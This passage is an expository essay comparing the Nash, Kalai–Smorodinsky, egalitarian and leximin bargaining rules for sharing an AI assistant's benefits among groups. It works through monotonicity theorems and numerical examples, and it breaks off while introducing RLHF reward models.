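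The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule can also leave a group worse off in cases where the Nash rule would not. Suppose the school assistant at first gives both groups of parents everything they ask of it. The feasible set is the unit square, and every rule in this comparison picks (1, 1). An update then adds an exam-coaching mode worth 2 to group 1 and nothing to group 2. This adds the option (2, 0), and the two groups' benefits sum to 2 everywhere on the edge from (1, 1) to (2, 0).

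Group 1's aspiration has doubled, so the rule must now give group 1 twice as much as group 2. It picks (4/3, 2/3), which the district can achieve by using the new mode on a third of the assignments. Group 2 loses a third of its benefit, which violates strong monotonicity. The Nash rule stays at (1, 1) because the product of the two groups' benefits is 1 there and 0.89 at (4/3, 2/3). The egalitarian rule also stays at (1, 1), since no other option gives both groups at least 1.

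If the new mode is worth M to group 1 instead of 2, the edge becomes x + (M − 1)y = M. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule requires x = My, which gives y = M/(2M − 1). As M grows, group 2's benefit approaches one half. The Nash rule also moves once M exceeds 2:

| Value of the new mode to group 1 (M) | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | (1, 1) | (1.13, 0.75) | (1, 1) |
| 2 | (1, 1) | (1.33, 0.67) | (1, 1) |
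| 10 | (5, 0.56) | (5.26, 0.53) | (1, 1) |
| 100 | (50, 0.505) | (50.25, 0.503) | (1, 1) |

For large M, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules almost agree, and both reduce group 2's benefit by nearly half. They differ most for modest improvements, where the Nash rule leaves group 2's benefit unchanged and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule reduces it by a quarter or a third.

Group 2 can even lose because of an option that nobody uses. Suppose the feasible set has corners at (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (1.5, 0.75) and (1.5, 0). The aspirations are 1.5 and 1, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule picks (1.29, 0.86). Adding (2, 0) raises group 1's aspiration to 2, and the rule moves to (1.5, 0.75). Group 2 loses an eighth of its benefit, even though (1.5, 0.75) was already available and the district never uses the new option. The Nash rule picks (1.5, 0.75) both before and after.

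Whether this is a defect depends on what an aspiration is supposed to measure. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023), which studies bargaining between agents who cannot affect each other causally, describes the idea of fairness behind the rule as the view that someone with better options should come out of the bargain better off. Treutlein rejects this idea and holds that fairness between two parties means splitting the gains from cooperation equally or according to differences in power. A defender of the rule could reply that group 1 gives up more than group 2 if the assistant stays at (1, 1), because group 1 could have had 2. But group 2 can fairly answer that it was content before the update and that its own wishes have not changed.

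The rule also gives each group a reason to press for abilities that help only itself. Suppose the update that added (2, 0) is followed by one that adds (0, 2). Both aspirations are now 2, and the outcome returns to (1, 1), where it was before either update. Group 2 recovers its loss, and group 1 falls from 4/3 to 1.

### The floor under the loss

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, like the Nash rule, guarantees each of n groups at least 1/n of its aspiration. A lottery can give equal chances to n options, where the i-th option gives group i its aspiration aᵢ. Group i then gets aᵢ with probability 1/n and at least zero otherwise, so its expected benefit is at least aᵢ/n. By free disposal, the option (a₁/n, a₂/n, …, aₙ/n) is therefore feasible. This option gives every group 1/n of its aspiration, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule picks the largest equal fraction that is feasible, so no group gets less.

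Treutlein calls this floor midpoint domination. He reports that Karos, Muto and Rachmilevitch (2018) use it, together with individual monotonicity and a weakened form of Nash's independence requirement, to single out the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule for any number of groups.

The floor limits how much a group can lose when options are only added. The group's old benefit was at most its old aspiration, and its aspiration cannot fall. It now gets at least 1/n of its new aspiration, so it keeps at least 1/n of its old benefit. With two groups, neither can lose more than half of its benefit, and the loss in the example with M = 100 is close to half.

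With many groups, a small minority is at more risk under the Nash rule, while a majority whose wishes are already met is at more risk under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. Suppose a hundred groups each have 1, the most any of them can get, and an update adds an option that gives 2 to one group and nothing to the others. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives that group 4/3 and each of the others 2/3, so ninety-nine groups lose a third of their benefit for one to gain a third. The Nash rule leaves every group at 1 unless the new option is worth more than 100 to the group that likes it. The Nash rule typically fails by taking a lot from one group to give the others a little, as in the earlier example of a hundred groups, where it took 90 per cent from one group to give each of the others 10 per cent more.

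### Three or more groups

The 1975 theorem does not extend to three groups. Suppose a third group, parents of children with dyslexia, wants only for the assistant to read its text aloud. The other two groups still disagree about whether it should give direct answers or hints, but reading aloud is compatible with both. The feasible set contains every option with x₁ + x₂ at most 1 and x₃ at most 1. Any Pareto optimal rule must give group 3 the value 1, because raising x₃ to 1 takes nothing from the other groups.

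An update adds the option (1, 1, 0), a behaviour that satisfies groups 1 and 2 completely but cannot be read aloud, perhaps because it works through interactive diagrams. The feasible set then contains every option in which no group gets more than 1 and the three benefits add up to at most 2. All three aspirations are still 1. The larger set is symmetric, since the assistant can fully satisfy any two groups if the third gets nothing, so a symmetric and Pareto optimal rule must pick (2/3, 2/3, 2/3). Group 3's benefit falls from 1 to 2/3.

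No rule for three or more groups can therefore satisfy Pareto optimality, symmetry and restricted monotonicity together, as Roth proved. With n groups, his larger set allows a total of n − 1, and each group gets (n − 1)/n. In the story of the diagrams, group 3 had everything it wanted because no behaviour satisfied both of the other groups. Once one did, group 3 lost out because that behaviour conflicted with what it wanted.

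*The impossibility of Paretian monotonic solutions* (García-Segarra and Ginés-Vilar, 2015) proves that with three or more groups, no rule combines full Pareto optimality with restricted monotonicity, even if the rule need not be symmetric. The school example shows why. For each group, the larger set contains a smaller set in which that group has no conflict with the others. In each smaller set, a Pareto optimal rule gives the group without a conflict the value 1. Restricted monotonicity would then require the rule to give all three groups 1 in the larger set, where the total cannot exceed 2.

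The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule keeps its guarantee for any number of groups only by giving up Pareto optimality. Before the update with the diagrams, every group has an aspiration of 1, so the rule gives all three the same benefit. Groups 1 and 2 cannot both get more than 1/2, so it picks (1/2, 1/2, 1/2), although (1/2, 1/2, 1) is available. *Implementing the Lexicographic Maxmin Bargaining Solution* (Goel and Krishnaswamy, 2018) gives the same example with the groups in a different order. After the update, all three groups rise to 2/3. Group 3 avoids a loss only because the rule had withheld half of its possible benefit before the update, which did not help the other groups. To withhold that benefit, the district would have to switch off reading aloud for half of the assignments.

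The result is worse when nothing can be switched off. Roth's own smaller set contains only lotteries over (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and disagreement, without free disposal. Disagreement is the only option in that set that gives all three groups the same benefit, so the rule gives everyone zero. Roth notes that the rule remains weakly Pareto optimal when free disposal holds.

An update can cause this waste. Suppose three groups each get 1, the most any of them can get, and an update adds the options (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0). The aspirations of groups 1 and 2 rise to 2, while group 3's stays at 1. The benefits of groups 1 and 2 can never add up to more than 2, so the largest equal fraction of their aspirations that all three groups can get is one half, and the rule picks (1, 1, 1/2). Group 3 loses half of its benefit and the other two gain nothing, even though (1, 1, 1) is still available. Individual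 monotonicity does not rule this out, because the aspirations of the other two groups have risen.

An obvious fix is to apply leximin to the fractions, making the smallest as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. This picks (1, 1, 1) in the example just given. In another example from Goel and Krishnaswamy, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule picks (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) and leximin picks (0.6, 0.6, 0.7). With two groups, both rules pick the same outcome. *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution* (Imai, 1983) shows that, for any number of groups, leximin applied to the fractions is the only rule that is efficient, symmetric and scale invariant, satisfies a version of Nash's independence requirement that holds the aspirations fixed, and is individually monotonic on what Imai calls comparable domains.

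The restriction to comparable domains is unavoidable because leximin is Pareto optimal, so the impossibility result applies to it too. Leximin gives the parents of children with dyslexia 1 before the update with the diagrams and 2/3 after it. A district with three or more groups must therefore either waste some benefit or withdraw the promise. If it refuses to switch off a harmless feature, group 3 has no guarantee against ending up worse off, even when all aspirations stay the same.

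The conflict disappears if every group can always give up a little of its benefit to raise every other group's benefit. Then any gain that one group could make without hurting the others can be spread over all groups, so every weakly Pareto optimal outcome is also Pareto optimal, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is efficient and individually monotonic for any number of groups. Dividing the assistant's hours usually works like this, because other groups can use the hours that one group gives up. Features such as reading aloud do not, because withholding them from one group frees nothing for the others.

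### When one party's own ability grows

In all these examples the shared system improves. Yoshihara (2005), in *Solidarity and Cooperative Bargaining Solutions*, considers people who become more able themselves. They differ in skill, meaning the amount of effective labour each supplies per hour. They produce goods together and use a bargaining rule to decide how long each person works and what each receives.

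Skill monotonicity requires that nobody loses when someone's skill rises and nobody's falls. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule's guarantee, individual monotonicity, does little to ensure this. When one person becomes more productive, there is more for everyone to claim, so the others' aspirations can rise too. If they do, individual monotonicity protects no one, not even the person whose skill has grown.

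Yoshihara had shown in 2003 that no efficient rule which treats identical people equally can combine skill monotonicity with independence of utility intensities. Independence of utility intensities means that the division must not change when one person's benefit from everything is multiplied by a constant. Yoshihara defends it as a matter of responsibility. If someone develops an expensive taste and now needs more to be as satisfied as before, the others don't owe them compensation. Dropping this requirement and keeping skill monotonicity leads to the egalitarian rule. Keeping it means weakening skill monotonicity, and Yoshihara offers two ways to do so:

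- **α-weak skill monotonicity:** nobody loses from a rise in skill if the outcome that the rule picks afterwards was already feasible and efficient before.
- **β-weak skill monotonicity:** nobody loses from a rise in skill if everyone's favourite outcome stays the same.

The Nash rule satisfies the α version. If the option with the largest product after the rise was available before, it had the largest product then too, so the rule picks the same option. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule satisfies the β version, which is restricted monotonicity stated in terms of skills. Yoshihara proves that each is the only efficient rule that treats identical people equally, is independent of utility intensities and satisfies its version. The result for Kalai–Smorodinsky covers only economies in which people can always trade benefit with one another. The α version forbids the kind of change seen in the example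 of the unused option (2, 0), where the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule switched to an outcome that had been available all along and left group 2 worse off.

Yoshihara finds the α version more appealing. Together with efficiency, it means that if someone's skill declines but the old outcome is still possible and efficient, everyone keeps what they had. He sees no particular ethical significance in the condition that favourite outcomes stay the same. That condition is also hard to meet in his model, and in his example of a case that meets it, everyone already has as much as they can use. But the α version does not apply whenever the rule adopts an outcome that was impossible before, which is how group 2 lost under the Nash rule when the school assistant learned to ask questions aloud.

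## Why does the egalitarian rule guarantee that nobody loses, and what does it cost?

The egalitarian rule gives every group the same benefit t and makes t as large as the feasible set allows. If an update only adds options, the old outcome (t, t, …, t) is still feasible, so the new equal benefit is at least t and nobody loses. This holds for any number of groups, however their aspirations change, so the exam-coaching update did not reduce group 2's benefit under this rule.

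The language-lesson example shows a drawback of the egalitarian rule. Before the assistant becomes fluent, group 1 can use only a fifth of the hours, so the best equal outcome is (0.2, 0.2), and three fifths of the hours go unused. After the update, both groups get 0.5. Group 2 gains only because the egalitarian rule had held it at 0.2 before the update, when the Nash rule would have given it 0.8.

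### Kalai's theorem

Ehud Kalai showed that strong monotonicity nearly determines the rule. The result comes from Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*. In the version that Kıbrıs gives, the egalitarian rule is the only one that is weakly Pareto optimal, symmetric, strongly monotonic and translation invariant. Translation invariance means that adding a constant to all of a group's benefits, including its disagreement benefit, adds the same constant to what it gets, which lets us set the disagreement point to zero. For two groups the proof goes as follows:

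1. Let (t, t) be the egalitarian outcome in the feasible set S, and let T be the square with corners (0, 0), (t, 0), (t, t) and (0, t). By free disposal, T lies inside S.
2. T is symmetric, so the rule must give both groups the same benefit there. Weak Pareto optimality makes that benefit t.
3. S is an expansion of T, so the rule must give each group at least t in S.
4. If (t, t) is Pareto optimal in S, no other option gives both groups at least t, and the rule must pick it.
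5. If (t, t) is only weakly Pareto optimal, one group, say group 1, can get more than t while group 2 gets t. Group 2 can then get more than t nowhere in S, since a lottery between the two options would give both groups more than t. Suppose the rule gives group 1 some x₁ above t. Add the option (t′, t′), with t′ between t and x₁. It is Pareto optimal in the enlarged set, so by steps 1 to 4 the rule picks it there. Group 1 has then fallen from x₁ to t′ in an expansion, which strong monotonicity forbids.

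The proof for the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule also starts from a small symmetric set, but that set has the same aspirations as S. The square used here usually has lower aspirations, so Step 3 needs a guarantee that holds even when everybody's aspirations rise.

Symmetry is the only requirement that makes the benefits equal. A district could instead give group 1 twice as much as group 2 and choose the largest t for which (2t, t) is feasible. Adding options cannot lower that t, so neither group loses, and the same is true of any other fixed ratio. Kalai called these rules proportional. Thomson (2022), in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, notes that Kalai allowed only positive weights, so every group gets something. The weights must not depend on the feasible set, because if the district resets them to the groups' current aspirations after every update, it is using the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

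There is also a route to the proportional rules that does not assume strong monotonicity. Carvalho (2021), in *Proportional Bargaining Solutions, Strictly Comprehensive Sets and the Axiom of Continuity*, states Kalai's theorem in a form improved by Roth. For two groups, it says that a rule is proportional exactly when it satisfies these conditions:

- Multiplying all benefits by the same number multiplies the outcome by that number.
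- Every group gets something.
- If the feasible set shrinks but still contains the chosen option, the choice stays the same.
- The rule is individually monotonic.
- Small changes in the feasible set produce only small changes in the outcome.

The Nash rule satisfies the condition about shrinking sets but is not individually monotonic, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is the other way round. A district that wants both properties and the other three must use a proportional rule, which is also strongly monotonic.

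Carvalho proves that continuity, the condition on small changes, follows from the other conditions when every group can always give up a little benefit to raise the others'. Otherwise it is needed, and Carvalho describes a rule that violates only continuity. With illustrative numbers, the rule gives group 1 its full aspiration and group 2 nine tenths of that amount whenever this is feasible, and otherwise divides benefits in the ratio 5 to 1. In the unit square the outcome is (1, 0.9). After the exam-coaching update it is (1.67, 0.33), so group 2 loses most of its benefit.

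Bossert and Peters (2022), in *Individual disagreement point concavity and the bargaining problem*, derive the same family from a condition on the disagreement point. Kalai also derived it from the requirement that bargaining in stages should give the same result as bargaining all at once. Samet and Kalai (1985), in *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games*, define egalitarian solutions for situations in which some of the parties can also cooperate without the rest. They show that, given some other weak requirements, only these solutions are monotonic.

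### When the rule can look at more than benefits

All these results assume welfarism, the view that only benefit levels matter, not what people want, own or can produce. The economist John Roemer criticised this assumption in *The mismarriage of bargaining theory and distributive justice* (1986) and later work. Chen and Maskin (1999), in *Bargaining, Production, and Monotonicity in Economic Environments*, agree that it is very strong. They point out that it rules out cutting a single good in half, which may be the most common way to divide it between two people.

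Their example works well with hours on a shared AI system. Two groups divide a fixed stock of hours, and each uses its share independently. The table shows what a share is worth to each group. Zero hours are worth zero, and values rise linearly between the columns. Neither group has the technology in the last row, but the proof below depends on it.

| Share of the hours | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
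| Benefit to group 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Benefit to group 2 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Benefit with the common technology | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

However the groups divide the hours, their benefits add up to 1, so the feasible set is the triangle x + y ≤ 1. Every symmetric and Pareto optimal rule picks (0.5, 0.5), which gives group 1 a quarter of the hours and group 2 three quarters. Splitting the hours equally would give (0.67, 0.33). The standard model does not include hours, so someone who thinks equal hours are fair cannot defend that view within it.

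Roemer had already studied people who divide goods without producing anything, using rules that may depend on the goods themselves. He showed that Pareto optimality, symmetry, continuity, resource monotonicity and one further condition lead to equal benefits. The further condition is that if two people first allocate the goods that only one of them likes, the division of the remaining goods should be the same as if they had allocated everything at once. Chen and Maskin accept that this seems reasonable but note that it implies welfarism in Roemer's setting, so little has been gained by not assuming welfarism from the start.

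Chen and Maskin drop the condition and add production. In their model two people divide a fixed stock of one or more inputs. Each then uses their share privately, so the other may be unable to check what comes out of it. A person's benefit depends on the inputs and on their own technology, which may be any continuous function that never falls as inputs increase. No agreement means no inputs for anyone. Lotteries over divisions are allowed, and the model covers only cases in which, among efficient outcomes, one person's gain is always the other's loss. They ask for three properties:

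- **Pareto optimality.**
- **Weak symmetry:** two people with identical technologies get the same benefit.
- **Technological monotonicity:** if technologies improve, neither person loses.

Weak symmetry is a weaker condition than ordinary symmetry, since it applies only when the technologies are identical and allows equal hours as an answer. Technological monotonicity is also weaker than strong monotonicity. Suppose group 1's benefit equals its share x of the hours, while group 2 gets 2x from a share of up to a third and ½x + ½ from a larger share. With half the hours, group 2 gets 0.75. An update then doubles what group 1 gets from every hour but reduces group 2's benefit to x. The feasible set grows even though the tool is now worse for group 2, which gets only 0.5 from half the hours. Dividing the hours equally therefore violates strong monotonicity, but not technological monotonicity,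 because group 2's own technology has become worse. The egalitarian rule gives both groups 0.67 before and after the update, but it does so by raising group 2's share from a third of the hours to two thirds.

Chen and Maskin defend technological monotonicity on two grounds. In a joint enterprise, fairness may require that everyone share in the gains from better technology. And if people can damage each other's production, a rule that lacks this property may give them a reason to do so.

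Their theorem is that the egalitarian rule is the only one with all three properties. The hours in the table show how the proof works:

1. Give both groups the common technology. They are now identical, so their benefits must be equal. Two groups with this technology can never get more than 1 in total, so Pareto optimality gives (0.5, 0.5).
2. Replace group 2's technology with its own, which is no better for any number of hours. Since improvements never make anyone lose, reversing one cannot make anyone gain. The division into a quarter and three quarters still gives (0.5, 0.5), so a Pareto optimal rule must pick it.
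3. Replace group 1's technology with its own, which is at least as good for any number of hours. Neither group may lose, and the total still cannot exceed 1, so the outcome stays at (0.5, 0.5).

Chen and Maskin show how to construct such a common technology for any two technologies in their model. If the equal outcome requires a lottery, they first replace the technologies with better ones that have the same efficient benefits and reach the equal outcome without a lottery.

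Dividing the hours equally and then sharing any remaining efficiency gain equally can still leave a group worse off, as the same example shows. After step 2, giving each group half the hours yields (0.5, 0.33). The groups could have 1 in total, so sharing the missing 0.17 equally gives (0.58, 0.42). If group 2's technology then improves to the common one, the groups are identical and each gets 0.5. Group 1 falls from 0.58 to 0.5 because group 2 can now use its hours better.

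The theorem depends on increasing returns. With the common technology, the middle half of the hours adds nothing and the last quarter adds as much as the first, as with a long computation that is useless until it finishes. Chen and Maskin note that if there is only one good and each extra unit is worth less than the one before, a fifty-fifty split has all three properties. A district that divides hours under these conditions can promise that nobody will lose from better technology, without comparing one group's benefit with another's. This applies to hours that each group uses for itself, not to how the assistant should behave towards everyone at once.

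Whether the theorem holds for three or more people remained open. In groups of that size, the efficient outcomes can include flat stretches, where one person can gain without the others losing anything, even though nobody has reached their maximum. Chen and Maskin's condition excludes flat stretches for two people but not for larger groups.

### Benefit that nobody uses

Suppose group 1 can get a benefit of up to 3 and group 2 up to 1, and the assistant can give both groups their maximum at once. The egalitarian rule picks (1, 1) although (3, 1) is available, because raising group 1 to 3 would make the benefits unequal, even though it would take nothing from group 2. To follow the rule, the district would have to switch off features that only group 1 uses and that bother nobody.

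Kıbrıs notes that the egalitarian rule is Pareto optimal whenever every group can always trade some of its benefit for the others'. Even then, the rule can give up a large gain for one group to avoid a small loss for another. If the edges of the rectangle are tilted slightly, so that the corners are at (0, 0), (0, 1.005), (3, 0.99) and (3.01, 0), the rule still picks (1, 1), which is now Pareto optimal. Moving to (3, 0.99) would triple group 1's benefit and reduce group 2's by one per cent.

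Leximin, applied to the benefits themselves, avoids the waste by picking (3, 1) in the rectangle. If an update then adds (2, 2), the smallest benefit can rise from 1 to 2, so leximin moves to (2, 2) and group 1 falls from 3 to 2. The egalitarian rule moves from (1, 1) to (2, 2), and both groups gain.

So the two rules end at the same outcome, and group 1 had more under leximin before the update. In every feasible set, the smallest benefit under leximin equals the egalitarian benefit, so leximin gives every group at least as much as the egalitarian rule does. The egalitarian rule's only advantage is that no group's benefit ever falls, and it achieves this by withholding benefits that a group might later lose. A district that uses leximin can still promise that the smallest benefit will never fall.

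Under leximin, group 1 can fall much further than from 3 to 2. If the rectangle extends to (100, 1) and an update adds (1.1, 1.1), group 1 loses 98.9 so that group 2 can gain 0.1. With two groups, neither can lose more than half its benefit under the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

No rule can be both Pareto optimal and strongly monotonic on all convex sets with free disposal, so every rule sometimes wastes possible gains or makes a group lose when options are added. Suppose that in rectangle A group 1 can have up to 3 and group 2 up to 1, and that in rectangle B the limits are reversed. A Pareto optimal rule must pick (3, 1) in A and (1, 3) in B, because both groups can have their maximum at once. Let C be the set of all options in A and B and all lotteries between them. Since C contains both rectangles, a strongly monotonic rule must then give each group at least 3 in C. But benefits add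 up to at most 4 in A and B, and so in every lottery between them, which means that C has no such option.

Kıbrıs lists serial dictatorship as strongly monotonic, which would make it a counterexample because it is also Pareto optimal. The rule gives the first group in a fixed order its maximum, then gives the second group the most that is still possible, and so on. It picks (1, 3) in B and (3, 1) in C, so group 2 falls from 3 to 1 and the listing is wrong. A plain dictatorship, which gives one group its maximum and the others only their disagreement payoffs, is strongly monotonic but only weakly Pareto optimal.

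The proof also limits the fraction of its benefit that a Pareto optimal rule can guarantee each group will keep. Let the rectangles reach to (M, 1) and (1, M), so that benefits in the combined set add up to at most M + 1. One of the groups must then get at most (M + 1)/2, although it got M in one of the rectangles. For large M this is a loss of nearly half. With n groups, the same construction leaves some group with little more than 1/n of what it had. The Nash rule guarantees that each group keeps more than 1/n of its benefit, and no Pareto optimal rule can guarantee a larger fraction.

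The conflict arises because the rule depends only on the current feasible set. A district that moved from A to C owes group 1 a benefit of 3, and one that moved from B to C owes group 2 the same. Each district could keep its promise, because (3, 1) and (1, 3) are both in C, but a rule that depends only on C must select the same outcome for both.

### A scale that stays the same

To give groups equal benefits, the district needs a common scale on which to measure them. *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) describes two views of the numbers in a bargaining problem. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules assume that the size of a number means nothing in itself, while the egalitarian rule assumes that the numbers measure something concrete, such as how much a person would be willing to pay.

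*Bargaining with nonanonymous disagreement*, a paper on bargaining in which the outcome of a breakdown depends on who causes it, reports that strong monotonicity and scale invariance are known to be incompatible in Nash's model. This holds only if no group dictates, because dictatorship has both properties. There is a short proof for two groups. Suppose a rule has both properties and gives the groups p₁ and p₂ in the unit square. By scale invariance, it gives them the same fractions of their aspirations in every rectangle. The triangle x + y ≤ 1 contains thin rectangles with corners arbitrarily close to (1, 0), so by strong monotonicity group 1 must get at least p₁ in the triangle. Other thin rectangles have corners arbitrarily close to (0, 1), so group 2 must get at least p₂. Therefore p₁ + p₂ is at most 1.

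In the unit square both groups could get 1 at once, but if the rule is weakly Pareto optimal, one group gets 1 and the other gets nothing. By the same argument with thin rectangles, the favoured group gets its aspiration in every feasible set. A rule that isn't weakly Pareto optimal can treat the groups alike, for example by giving each of them half of its aspiration. This is always feasible, no group loses when the set expands, and the rule needs no common scale. But in the unit square each group gets only half of what both could have had.

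The guarantee holds even if the scale is incorrect, as long as it stays the same from one update to the next. Measuring group 1's benefit in units twice as large has the same effect as giving that group a weight of two, and every proportional rule with fixed weights is strongly monotonic. The scale does determine how much each group gets, which people may well dispute.

A developer could easily break this condition without noticing. Suppose the groups' benefits are reward scores, and after each new model the developer rescales them so that each group's best available behaviour scores 1. This prevents a group with large scores from dominating the objective, but it also turns each score into a fraction of the group's current aspiration. Giving every group the same score is then the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

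After the exam-coaching update, for example, the developer would halve group 1's scores. The best equal score would then be 2/3, which is the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome (4/3, 2/3) in the old units. Comparing the rescaled scores over time is also misleading, because both groups' scores fall from 1 to 2/3 although group 1 is better off by a third.

Chen and Maskin suggest a way to fix the scale without judging who is better off than whom. Each person assigns a benefit of 1 to the best outcome they could have under any possible technology. The egalitarian rule then gives everyone the same fraction of their maximum benefit. New technology does not change this maximum, so the guarantee that nobody loses still holds.

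Suppose the ultimate best is 2 for group 1 and 1 for group 2, measured in the units of the exam-coaching example. The rule must give group 1 twice as much as group 2, so it picks (1, 0.5) in the unit square and (4/3, 2/3) after the update, and nobody loses. Rescaling after each model leads to the same final outcome, but group 2 then falls to 2/3 from 1 instead of rising to it from 0.5. Under the egalitarian rule, group 2 therefore gets only half of its possible benefit before the update, because the fixed ratio reflects an ability that does not yet exist.

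The proposal also needs people to know their ultimate best. Few parents in 2019 could have listed what they might want from an AI tutor. If they revise the list whenever a new model impresses them, the scale changes with every release and the guarantee no longer holds. People would also have a reason to exaggerate. If group 1 claims an ultimate best of 4 instead of 2, the outcome after the update is (1.6, 0.4).

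### Comparing the rules

Xu and Yoshihara (2008), in *The Behaviour of Solutions to Bargaining Problems on the Basis of Solidarity*, characterise the rules without the usual monotonicity requirements, which provides a check on this comparison. They use a property called solidarity, which requires that any change in the feasible set makes all groups gain, makes them all lose, or leaves every benefit unchanged. Unlike strong monotonicity, solidarity covers changes that add some options and remove others. Almost transferable benefit, the condition that Gugl and Leroux found for the Nash rule, is a condition for groups to gain or lose together in this way.

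The egalitarian rule is the only weakly Pareto optimal and symmetric rule that satisfies solidarity. With two groups, suppose a rule gives them unequal benefits in some feasible set, say 1 and 3. In the triangle x + y ≤ 4, symmetry and weak Pareto optimality require (2, 2). Moving from the first set to the triangle helps one group and hurts the other, which violates solidarity. So the rule must always give equal benefits, and by weak Pareto optimality it must make them as large as possible.

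The working-paper version from 2006 replaces solidarity with two milder requirements. Under both, the chosen outcome should stand if it is still available and Pareto optimal. One applies when options are removed, and the other when options are added. For the school district, this means leaving the assistant's settings alone after an update unless a change could help someone without hurting anyone else. Xu and Yoshihara prove that, given weak Pareto optimality and symmetry, only the egalitarian rule meets both requirements. The Nash rule fails the requirement about added options. When the exam-coaching mode is worth 10 to group 1, the Nash choice moves from (1, 1) to (5, 0.56), although (1, 1) is still Pareto optimal.

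The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule satisfies solidarity when aspirations stay the same, and it is the only weakly Pareto optimal, symmetric and scale invariant rule that does. Xu and Yoshihara conclude that the egalitarian rule "fares the best" in terms of solidarity, but that ranking doesn't account for the benefit the rule can leave unused or its need for a common scale.

In the table below, leximin means leximin applied to benefits on a common scale. With two groups, it gives a group more than the egalitarian benefit only when the other group has reached its aspiration. A group can therefore lose only if the other's aspiration rises. With three groups, a group can lose even if neither of the others' aspirations rises, as in the example with the dyslexia group.

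| Rule | When a group is safe from loss | Least it keeps of its old benefit in any expansion, with n groups | Pareto optimal | Common scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Not even when all aspirations stay the same | More than 1/n | Yes | Not needed |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | When no other group's aspiration rises | At least 1/n | Yes with two groups, only weakly with more | Not needed |
| Egalitarian | In every expansion | All of it | Only weakly, unless groups can always trade benefit | Needed, and must stay fixed |
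| Leximin | With two groups, when the other's aspiration does not rise; with more, not even when all aspirations stay the same | No minimum | Yes | Needed, and must stay fixed |

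## Do the guarantees hold when all groups share one model?

Most of the guarantees so far rely on lotteries and free disposal, which suit a resource people can divide, such as hours on a server. A single model that everybody uses may allow neither. The developer may have only two or three finished models, and may not want to switch between them at random because a school, for example, expects its assistant to treat the same question the same way every day. The developer also often can't or won't make a model worse for one group alone.

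### Choosing between two models

Suppose the only model so far gives group 1 a benefit of 5 and group 2 a benefit of 3. A new model gives each group 4, and the developer can release either. The new model raises the smallest benefit from 3 to 4 and the product from 15 to 16, so rules that maximise the minimum or the product both switch to it, and group 1 falls from 5 to 4. A rule that maximises the smallest fraction of aspirations also switches. The aspirations are now 5 and 4, so the smallest fraction is 0.75 with the old model and 0.8 with the new one.

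Under the strict egalitarian rule, the outcome goes from (3, 3) to (4, 4), so nobody loses, but again only because the rule would have held group 1 at 3 from the start. To do that, the developer would have to make the first model worse for group 1 and leave it unchanged for group 2. If it can't, the only way to give the groups equal benefits is to release nothing, since a lottery between the model and no model still gives them expected benefits in a ratio of 5 to 3.

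Maximising the minimum still guarantees that the smallest gain never falls. So the worse-off group, group 2, could not have lost from any new model, while group 1 was guaranteed only a gain of at least 3. In general, this rule ensures that whichever group is worst off today will not lose, and that no other group's gain will fall below the worst-off group's current gain.

Without lotteries, the limits on how much a group can lose also disappear. If the old model gives (1, 1) and the new one gives (100, 0.02), the product of the benefits doubles, so the Nash rule picks the new model and group 2 loses 98 per cent of its benefit. With lotteries over the two models, the rule would pick about (51, 0.505), and group 2 would keep about half. The earlier proof that each group keeps more than 1/n of its benefit relied on mixing the old outcome with the new one, which a developer who must pick one model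 cannot do.

The economist Hervé Moulin gives an example in which the options are places for a town to build one facility that everyone wants nearby. The town lies along a road with junctions A, B, C, D and E, spaced 6, 5, 5 and 6 apart, and its residents are spread evenly along the road. Moulin compares the Nash rule with an egalitarian rule, which minimizes the longest trip, and a utilitarian rule, which minimizes the total distance. All three choose C, where the longest trip is 11.

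Then the town builds a new junction, X, with roads of length 3 to B and to D and a road of length 4 to C. All three rules now choose X, and the longest trip falls to 9. But everyone who lives within 4 of C on the old road, 8/22 of the residents, now has a longer trip, and a person living at C goes from 0 to 4. The average trip for residents of the old road falls only from 5.5 to 5.4. The new roads didn't directly take anything away from anyone, since C is still available and no trip to it has become longer. But the town can choose only one site, just as groups sharing a model have only one model, so it can't move the building for some residents without moving it for everyone.

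A model that answers partly at random can supply the missing lotteries. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study a model that makes many choices between two actions, taking each action with some probability. A person's benefit is how much better the model does for them, on average, than a coin toss. They assume that each person's benefit from an action is a weighted sum of fixed features of that action, and prove that the set of effects such models can achieve, or come arbitrarily close to, is convex. A single model can have the same expected effects as drawing one person at random and deploying that person's favourite model.

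Sharing one model does not guarantee free disposal. If two groups have identical preferences, for example, every model benefits them equally, so no model lowers the benefit of just one. The Nash rule's floor needs only lotteries, so it still holds when the set of achievable effects expands. The argument that groups are protected under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule uses free disposal, so it does not carry over.

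### What the rewards measure

Developers usually train language models on people's preferences by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to score the preferred responses higher, and the developer trains the language model to score well without moving far from its starting version. The usual reward model assumes that someone prefers response y₁ to y₂ with probability

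1 / (1 + e^−(r(y₁) − r(y₂))),

where r is the reward. A difference of 1 in reward means choosing the better response 73 per cent of the time.

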